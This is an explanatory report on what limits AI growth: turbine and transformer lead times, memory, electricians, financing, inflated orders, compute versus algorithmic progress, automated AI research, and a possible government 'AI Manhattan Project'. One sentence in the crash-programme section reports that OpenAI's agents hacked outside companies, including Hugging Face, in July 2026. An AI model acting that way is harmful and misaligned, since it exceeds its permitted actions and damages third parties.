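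A turbine maker cannot shorten this wait just by adding assembly halls, because it also needs blades that are difficult to cast. The first blades behind the burner sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. They survive because air flows through narrow channels inside them, and because the foundry grows each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, without the internal boundaries along which hot metal slowly gives way. To make one, workers form a ceramic mould around a wax copy, melt out the wax, pour in the alloy under vacuum and cool it very slowly from one end. Two American companies, Precision Castparts and Howmet Aerospace, dominate this work and also make blades for jet engines. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much castings, rather than other parts or the manufacturers' caution, are holding back turbine output.

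Turbine makers have reasons to be cautious too. Orders for gas turbines collapsed in the late 2010s, and in December 2017 General Electric, which then owned the business that became GE Vernova, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division. Turbine makers also have to plan for a much more distant market than memory makers do, since several generations of AI chips will be released and replaced before a turbine ordered today produces any power.

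Every large site also needs transformers, which reduce transmission-line voltage to a level the data centre can use. Manufacturers design the biggest ones for a particular site, wind much of the copper by hand, and use a special steel that few mills produce. Before the pandemic, buyers could expect delivery in about a year, but large units now commonly take two to four years because utilities replacing old equipment, wind and solar developers, and data centres all order from the same factories.

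Some data centres could manage with less equipment. Brent Nelson of Ascend Analytics, an energy consultancy, told TechCrunch that most data centres would do better with a smaller grid connection and large batteries than with their own gas plant. The batteries would supply power when demand exceeded what the connection could provide, or when the utility asked the data centre to cut back. This works best where the grid is short of power for only a few hours at a time, and doesn't help at sites where no grid connection is available.

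### Electricians, sites and money

The electrical work in a data centre is more difficult than building the shell, and an American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. Builders of chip factories, power stations and substations need the same electricians. A developer can attract them by paying more, but in the short run they have to come from other sites, as did the machinists whom the War Production Board moved to the K-25 pump factory in 1944.

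Residents can also stop a project that has both money and equipment. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly overturned the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago and ordered a new assessment of its effect on the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said it would propose an air-cooled one, which needs less water. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the main worry is electricity bills. A study for the state legislature found that data centres were paying the full cost of their service, but building power plants and lines for future demand could still add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill.

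Funding has become less certain during 2026. The largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction out of profits, but smaller companies that rent out AI chips mostly borrow. According to Fakti.bg, CoreWeave, one of the biggest of these smaller companies, planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, has said that it won't expand if the price is too high. IREN, a rival, increased its net debt from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its shares fell 42% in a month.

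Suppliers are now helping their customers pay. By one estimate, companies that Nvidia has invested in could provide about a quarter of its revenue next year. Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* reports that Nvidia has discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion of financing for an eight-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, would build it and lease it to OpenAI. The site would draw more than four times as much power as all the computing capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If lenders want the chip supplier to guarantee that much, they evidently don't think OpenAI's promise to pay rent is enough.

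### How the tightest constraint has moved

In 2023 the limit was chip packaging. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that September that the company was short of CoWoS packaging capacity rather than chips, and would need about a year and a half to catch up. By the end of 2025 TSMC had almost five times as much of this capacity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that November that Microsoft was instead short of power and of finished buildings close to it, and could end up with chips in storage that it had nowhere to plug in.

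In 2026 a memory shortage raised computer prices for all buyers. Electricity was no easier to get than before, so the industry no longer had a single bottleneck. A company that had secured electricity years earlier might be waiting for accelerators, while another might have accelerators on order but no site ready for them.

The limit also depends on when the company wants its data centre. For accelerators due in early 2027, memory is the most likely limit, because nobody can finish a new memory factory by then. For a site that a developer starts planning now, the most likely limit is power, because turbines take about five years and memory factories take two or three.

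These shortages, including those of memory and power, have kept the AI industry from growing as fast as its customers want, but none has stopped its growth, whereas a wartime uranium enrichment plant could produce nothing without barriers. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion between the second and third quarters of its financial year, an annualised rate of about 56%. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, says demand exceeds what her company can supply, but she still expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027.

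### Orders that may not be real

Queues and order books overstate demand when joining them costs little. A developer who wants one data centre can apply for a connection in five places, build wherever it is approved first, and drop the other four applications. By the end of 2025, the Texas grid operator had received requests for more than 200 gigawatts from data centres and other large users. The highest recorded demand from all customers in Texas was about 85 gigawatts.

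Ohio provides a rough measure of how many such requests are serious. In 2025 the state's regulator allowed AEP Ohio, a utility, to charge large new data centres for at least 85% of the capacity they had asked for, even if they used less. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which was still a great deal of power for one utility. Some of the developers who dropped out may have had real projects that could not meet the new terms, so the purely speculative share was probably below the 57% that disappeared.

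SoftBank's turbine orders show that speculative demand also reaches factories and can be expensive. In its results of 10 November 2026, the company recorded a loss of $3.73 billion on American power equipment. Based on the yen figures in EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026), about three quarters of the loss was advance payments that SoftBank could not get back, and the rest was the cost of changing and settling contracts. SoftBank had reserved more than 13 gigawatts of turbines, about 50% more than it needed. It told investors that it had ordered the equipment because it expected shortages, and denied Elon Musk's claim that it had defaulted.

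The loss looks more reasonable when compared with the cost of the data centre. The 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that SoftBank plans for the Ohio site will cost $33 billion, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt. The financing under discussion for the data centre comes to about $31 billion per gigawatt. If SoftBank borrowed the whole $250 billion at 6% and had to wait for turbines, it would pay $15 billion a year in interest on idle equipment. The write-down equals three months of that interest. Peter Gardett, who runs the energy research company Noreva, told TechCrunch that SoftBank had effectively had no choice but to reserve more turbines than it needed to get them sooner.

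SoftBank's approach was sensible for SoftBank, but it made the queue longer for everyone else. Suppose customers need 100 turbines and the factories make 20 a year, so the real wait is five years. If every customer orders 50% extra, the order book grows to 150 turbines and the quoted wait to seven and a half years, which gives the next customer more reason to order extra. When customers cancel the extra orders, the order book shrinks by a third, although their need for power hasn't changed.

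SoftBank's $3.7 billion loss on gas turbines is weak evidence that AI needs less electricity than people thought. Financial Times' *SoftBank’s failed bet on gas turbines for AI drove $3.7bn charge* (2026) attributes the loss to SoftBank ordering too many small turbines while the industry was moving to more efficient models. The company still plans to build the Ohio plant. Jolyen's *SoftBank Reports $3.7 Billion Loss From Excess AI Power Equipment Orders* adds that SoftBank had paid about $9.5 billion in advance and expects to recover part of the remaining balance through its projects and future purchases. The turbine makers kept the non-refundable money, and this kind of protection makes cautious suppliers more willing to expand.

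Altman raised a similar problem with chips at an event held by the news company Semafor on 16 November 2026. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI Growth*, describes the problem as many suppliers planning around the same few buyers. Altman's explanation, as reported by the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇 (Gelonghui) in *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), is that for a long time there was essentially one supplier of AI chips, so anyone planning production could get a fairly good estimate of total demand by asking companies like OpenAI how much they expected to buy. Now there are several suppliers, and each assumes that OpenAI will buy all the chips that supplier can make.

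If OpenAI wants 100,000 chips and three designers each expect to sell it 60,000, the designers will together order parts for 180,000. Makers of memory, packaging and optical cables then receive inflated orders. TSMC, which manufactures for nearly all the designers, is more likely to notice the overlap than a company that makes one component for one of them.

Altman has a financial interest in giving this warning, because a buyer gets better prices from suppliers who think they are competing for his orders. But he would gain even more if they all built too much, and a warning makes that less likely. He also said that supply was still behind demand for the moment. That is consistent with his warning, because suppliers are now deciding on factories that will open in 2028 or later, and by then customers may have run out of powered buildings or money.

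Investors were already nervous when Duprey's article appeared, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in the previous month. Marciniak compares the present boom with American telecommunications in the late 1990s, when rival companies each laid fibre-optic cable to carry the same expected internet traffic. Their investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002. Several went bankrupt, but internet traffic kept growing and later companies used the cable.

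The comparison with the fibre boom of the late 1990s is imperfect, since profitable companies are funding much of the AI construction and already have paying customers for it. But if they have overbuilt, they will have less to salvage. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful ten years later, whereas accelerators, which account for most of the money spent on AI construction, lose their value within a few years as better ones replace them. Turbines, transformers and grid connections last for decades, and others would use them after an AI slump.

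## Is AI progress limited by computing capacity or by ideas?

A shortage of AI chips directly limits how much AI can be used. Once every chip is in use, a company cannot serve more customers until it gets more chips or reduces the computing its models need. The effect on progress is less direct, because researchers may find methods that produce a better model with the same chips. A shortage therefore slows progress only to the extent that better methods cannot make up for the missing computing capacity.

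### Surface area and the runway

In 2020 Levin and Maas asked how we could tell when building artificial general intelligence (AGI) had become a matter of money and engineering. Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how many people can usefully work on it at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each building on the last, so hiring thousands more researchers makes little difference. As the theory improves, the problem splits into well-defined parts that separate teams can work on in parallel. The "runway" to AGI begins when the surface area is large enough that funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project could finish the job within a few years.

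They illustrate this with nuclear physics. In 1932, the US government could have spent 40% of national output on the field's military uses and would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

Levin and Maas described three ways AGI might arrive. They thought it most likely that AI would reach a "runway", a stage at which a huge budget could produce AGI, but only after more basic research. AI might also be on the runway already, if models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 needed only more weights, data and compute. Or there might never be a runway, because one cheap discovery would suddenly produce AGI on existing machines, in which case a huge budget would never have been much use.

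Levin and Maas took small budgets as evidence that AGI was not yet achievable through a large, well-funded effort. No AI laboratory had funding of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. They reasoned that those companies would have been investing far more if a laboratory could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

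### What the budgets of 2026 show

Private companies are now investing in AI on a scale that Levin and Maas thought would be effectively beyond them. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American output, which Levin and Maas converted to about $80 billion a year. OpenAI's $750 billion projection for compute would average $150 billion a year if it covers five years. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined.

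This spending shows that the companies have found something useful to buy, but it may not be AGI. In 2020 AI laboratories had little to sell, so anyone funding them heavily would have been betting on research. Today about half of OpenAI's compute serves users, and a data centre can pay for itself even if its models never become generally intelligent. The budgets are also not independent evidence, because each company is partly reacting to its rivals' spending. The companies could all be wrong, as DARPA's planners were in 1983.

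Levin and Maas suggested other signs of a runway, and AI shows only some of them. AI research has become much more capital-intensive, and developers can predict fairly well how some kinds of performance improve with compute. But there is still no agreed list of sub-problems that, once solved, would add up to AGI. Feedback is also slow. Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more.

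### How fast do better methods replace compute?

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They warn that there is little data on models released since 2024.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Researchers usually work out how much a model's performance improved, subtract what the extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several estimates, which look like this as yearly multiples:

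| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Language models, all methods together | 3.6 times | 2 to 37 |
| Pre-training gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | None given |

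(The range for running open models is a 90% interval, and the others are 95% intervals.) Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of 10 times a year for all methods together.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, their combined effect grows 13.5-fold, with compute contributing slightly more than half. Tadepalli applies a similar split to the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better methods. If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise to about 285 days. His range for the share, 31% to 71%, gives a doubling time of 6 to 14 months.

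Methods might not keep improving at the same rate, because many innovations only help in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results both papers use, retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. A developer who never built a bigger model would therefore have gained only about 2.6-fold over those 11 years.

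Cunningham and colleagues show why this matters with two simple formulas, in which A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so both formulas give a capability of 10,000. If researchers double A, the first formula gives 20,000, but the second still gives 10,000 because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. If they also double T, the second formula gives 40,000. The second formula is a deliberately extreme case, and Gundlach's result relies on extrapolation, but together they show how rapid algorithmic progress can depend on growing compute.

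### Laboratories short of compute

In October 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI faced hard decisions about how to divide its compute among many good ideas. He was raising money for more compute at the time, but the company's later behaviour is consistent with a shortage. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Those systems use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so the share after the increase could be large or still small.

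Chinese developers have had to work with fewer and weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek put the cost of the run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 performed about as well as leading American models from earlier that year.

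DeepSeek's work is good evidence that better methods can replace some compute, but not that the company had stopped needing chips. If efficiency improves threefold a year, any developer can match a year-old model with a third of the compute. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. For Lin's team, the shortage affected deployment first and research as a result.

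### Is scaling enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued since 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than compute, plentiful and varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. Supporters of this view often cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that general methods which exploit growing compute had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge.

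Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Sutton himself said in 2025 that language models were a dead end, because they learn by imitating people rather than from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a middle position in November 2025, saying that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers.

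If LeCun is right, progress should eventually slow however much compute companies add. Tadepalli's data, which run to 2025, show no such slowdown in METR's time horizon. But METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal and automatic scoring, and LeCun's doubts are mainly about the messier physical world. The record doesn't fully support the scaling view either, because the reasoning models of 2024 came from post-training methods that researchers first had to discover. Those methods then worked better with more compute, as Amodei would expect.

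Both sides may be partly right. More compute could keep improving the next few models even if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

### A hundred times the researchers, and no more chips

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A standard formula for research output that uses it is

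Y = [0.5K^r + 0.5L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. The weights of 0.5 are only for illustration. Start with K and L both at 1, so that Y is 1. Then keep K fixed and raise L to 100, as might happen if AI systems could do researchers' work. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and

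Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25

With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and output rises tenfold. An elasticity of 0 gives the fixed recipe of the "min" formula, in which extra labour adds nothing.

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour alone can't raise output past a certain ceiling. At 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original output, and a hundredfold increase in labour almost reaches it. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original output, and the same increase in labour raises output to only 7.5 times the original. So even if compute limits output in theory, it could be a long time before that limit holds anyone back.

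Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from how much of each OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more compute per researcher. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

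Counting experiments instead of raw compute changed the result completely. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the largest models, its price has risen faster than researchers' pay, because those models have grown so much. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can't manage without something. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is below the minimum the model allows but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

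The table applies the illustrative formula to these estimates and to two of Whitfill and Wu's checks on the first one.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Counting near-frontier experiments | About 0 | 1 |
| Raw compute, priced differently | 0.89 | 7 |
| Raw compute, 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 22 |
| Raw compute, main estimate | 2.58 | 35 |

The data are too weak to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI. They acknowledge that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result, since the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results,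 but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, the level above which inputs easily replace each other.

Much depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing capacity needed for one full-size test. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small tests may reveal little about ever larger models. Extrapolation would also have to keep improving, because in Whitfill and Wu's model a single improvement gives researchers more experiments at first but leaves the elasticity unchanged, so the ceiling remains.

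### Would compute hold back AI systems that do AI research?

An estimate of a hundredfold increase in research labour may be too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. If the AI systems then made themselves more efficient, the same chips could run more of them.

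Fully automating AI research could cause progress to keep speeding up without more chips or people. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvements makes the next one faster. Estimates from past AI research put the gain at 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns this high would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it down.

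The need to run experiments could limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is below 1, the acceleration dies out unless each advance makes the next one easier to find. They consider that exception implausible, because human researchers could then have set off the same acceleration on their own.

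Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how close the industry is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** They put this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
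- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Their estimate is 6.5 index points for each unit of growth in the logarithm of efficiency.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more index point, for which they found almost no direct evidence.

The gain in research productivity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. One test compares two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, well short of 15%. Even 9% is probably an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate such gains and labour is only one input to research.

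The comparison offers only limited reassurance because the threshold depends on how fast methods are improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% estimate is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising.

On the other hand, their threshold does not account for Gundlach's evidence that better methods need bigger models. They also warn that growth spurts may be temporary. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute and AI systems can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the model would be only twice as efficient.

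Tadepalli's result is more evenly balanced. In his model, AI systems have to take over new research tasks quickly enough. The computing power needed to run them also has to fall, because otherwise the same chips are spread over more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and the second was usually harder to meet. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

His model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop them. One of his alternative figures suggests that such a shortage matters. In his main calculation, efficiency grows 1.07 times as fast as research staff, just above the threshold of 1. If research effort also includes experiment compute, it has grown faster and the ratio falls to 0.8.

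In practice compute would not stay fixed, because better AI earns money that buys more chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that extra compute can speed up research without making it self-amplifying. In his model, research becomes self-amplifying only if each improvement in AI raises research productivity by more than the next improvement gets harder. Even then, the time needed to build and test each new model limits the pace. If each gain produces another 1.5 times as large, and a new model takes six months, the gains can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many chips a company has.

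AI companies could learn much more about the role of experiments by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

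## Could a government crash programme remove AI's bottlenecks?

Since 2024, American officials and writers have proposed an "AI Manhattan Project", in which the government would take charge of the race to build AGI. Such a project could pool companies' chips and move their orders to the front of queues. It could do much less to increase the supply of memory, packaging and turbines, because the factories take years to build and many are abroad.

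### From an essay to a task force

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024 with a 165-page essay, "Situational Awareness". He had by then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In the essay's chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

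Aschenbrenner favours a government project mainly because he thinks that private companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that no chief executive should command superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Such a project could address both concerns without increasing chip production.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. The commission asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating" on items the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of the two grades in today's priority system, much as AAA was the highest in 1942.

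The Energy Department, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, also adopted the comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which officials likened to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission aims to use AI in scientific research, and it is small. *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports just over $5 billion in federal commitments and a first round of 278 projects, most led by universities.

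Aschenbrenner expected a frightening event, such as AI systems hacking critical targets on their own, to push Washington into a full project. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The government responded with a voluntary accord on outside evaluators and then a "Super Intelligence Force". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes the force as a task force that coordinates federal agencies and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on the dangers of regulating too much. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but so far the government has chosen oversight and not tried to merge the laboratories.

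### Would the government add much money?

| Spending | Share of US output | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo alone, at its peak | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| All of NASA, at its Apollo peak | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| Nvidia's worldwide sales, late 2026 | 1.4% | $430 billion |

Sources agree on the Manhattan Project's share of economic output but differ on Apollo's. Berg and Ho (2025) put it at 0.8% in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, while Aschenbrenner puts it at 0.4%, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The figures differ because the higher one covers all of NASA's spending, including satellites and planetary probes, and Apollo took about half of the agency's money in the mid-1960s.

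Nvidia's figure is its latest quarterly revenue multiplied by four. It overstates American spending because some customers and data centres are in other countries, but it leaves out buildings, power and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Adding up the capital budgets of the largest technology companies would give a higher total, but those budgets also pay for Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and data centres abroad.

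With any of these adjustments, a federal programme would raise spending on AI by a far smaller factor than the Manhattan Project achieved after 1942, when spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold. If a programme of the same size relative to the economy spent every dollar on Nvidia's products, it would raise Nvidia's sales by at most 28%, because part of the money would replace what companies would have spent anyway.

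### Epoch AI's estimate for 2027

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that a national project could complete a training run of up to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the size of the largest run when they wrote and 10,000 times the size of the one that produced GPT-4. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' compute and that money and political support would not run short.

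They reached it in two ways. The first starts with NASA's peak share of output, $244 billion a year, for three years:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware, and the bracketed term allows for chips that perform 30% more operations per dollar each year. A dollar's worth of H100 performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds. The chips achieve 40% of their top speed, and a less precise number format doubles their speed.

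For the second method, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales and the American share of the world's AI compute. They arrived at about 27 million H100-equivalents, which they said could do around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Under the first method's assumptions, the same chips would do about 1.9 × 10²⁹, very close to the headline figure.

The spending assumption has held up well. The second method needs about $230 billion a year of hardware in the United States, just over half of Nvidia's current worldwide sales. The amount of computing this would buy is less certain, because memory has become so expensive that each dollar may buy less than Berg and Ho expected. Their figure of 27 million H100-equivalents is also 16 times what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

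Power is the weakest part of the estimate. Berg and Ho calculated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. They expected newer chips to be more efficient, which roughly halves that figure. To reach 7.4 gigawatts, they seem to have multiplied by 0.4 again, as if a chip running at 40% of its top calculating speed used only 40% of its power, but chips waiting for data still use a lot of electricity. Without that step, the total is about 18.5 gigawatts.

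OpenAI's power use supports the higher figure. Its 1.7 million H100-equivalents drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and at that rate 27 million would draw 30 gigawatts. If efficiency improved for two years at the rate Berg and Ho assumed, that capacity would draw about 15 gigawatts.

The difference changes Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would not be a bottleneck. They counted on 8.8 gigawatts of new gas generation planned for 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but only about half of 18.5. Their fallback was to take electricity from existing power stations. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, where developers already planned 4.5 gigawatts, supplying the rest of the 7.4 gigawatts this way would take 6% of the state's generating capacity, rising to 29% for 18.5 gigawatts. New plants have also become more expensive. Berg and Ho allowed $8 billion for all the generation, or $1.1 billion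 per gigawatt, while SoftBank expects to pay $3.6 billion per gigawatt in Ohio.

A project starting now would therefore be very unlikely to complete such a run by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho themselves warned that making a training run a thousand times larger normally requires a series of smaller test runs, which take time no matter how many chips are available.

Pooling existing chips is more realistic. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, equivalent to about a year of growth at the recent rate. But the companies need those chips to serve customers and run experiments. If the government left half of them in commercial use, the gain would fall to roughly six months of growth.

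### What emergency powers can do

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put some orders ahead of others and allocate scarce goods. Section 303 also lets the government make purchases and commitments and provide financial support, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. Trump used it for oil in October 2026. In his memo, he blamed tight financing, long lead times, permits and supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Data centre builders mainly complain about the same problems.

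Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for stretching the law to subsidise favoured industries. Even so, the Act does not let a president choose a company's managers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a report that Pentagon leaders considered invoking it to get Jensen Huang his job back as Nvidia's chief executive, which the Pentagon denied. An official said that the Act could, however, force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. Congress let the Act's requisition powers lapse in 1953, although Berg and Ho thought that it allowed the government to requisition power supplies. A project would therefore have to rely on the Act's power to allocate, or ask for a new law.

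A priority rating works best for a small buyer in a large market. Suppose turbine factories make 20 machines a year and have orders for 100. If a national project needs 10, a rating gets them within six months, and every other buyer waits six months longer. AI companies are no longer small buyers of the parts they lack most. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a rating could divert very little from other buyers. It could put one AI company ahead of the others, but a DX rating for the whole industry would not, because every company would have the same priority.

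Adding supply takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that substantially upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. It estimates four to five years for a new cutting-edge factory, including permits. It also expects each tenfold increase in a company's compute to lengthen lead times by about a year. A determined government might shorten these times, and Elon Musk's company xAI completed a huge data centre in 122 days when one to two years was normal. But TSMC already had the factories and knowledge to make the chips xAI installed.

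The government could also use Section 303 to pay for new turbine-blade foundries and more apprenticeships for electricians, but both would take years to produce results. Until then, it could only move skilled workers between employers, as it did with machinists in 1944.

Political opposition and trade policy could slow construction too. LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026) reports that New York has stopped new data centres for a year, 16 other states are considering bans, and at least 100 municipalities have adopted bans. Trump has threatened a "huge tax" on companies that build data centres abroad, which might bring more of them to the United States without increasing the world's supply of chips. In August he restricted Chinese-made grid equipment, including the large batteries that can let a data centre use a smaller grid connection. The consultancy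 Rystad Energy, cited in UA.News' *Rystad* (2026), found that China supplied half of American lithium-ion battery imports by value, and that no other country could replace it at that scale.

### Factories that Washington cannot order

In 1942 the US government could give orders to almost every company it needed. Chrysler, Allis-Chalmers and Tennessee Eastman were all American, and the Congolese uranium was already in New York. Chrysler could convert a car factory to nickel-plating because the skills were similar.

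Car factories cannot switch to making AI accelerators. The nearest candidates for conversion are chip factories that make phone processors or ordinary memory, and most of the important ones are in Taiwan and South Korea. They depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands and on silicon wafers and specialised chemicals from Japan. Washington can direct Nvidia, Micron's American plants and GE Vernova, but it cannot compel TSMC to clear its production lines in Taiwan. The Pentagon has agreements under which companies in several allied countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, may give its orders priority, but the agreements are voluntary.

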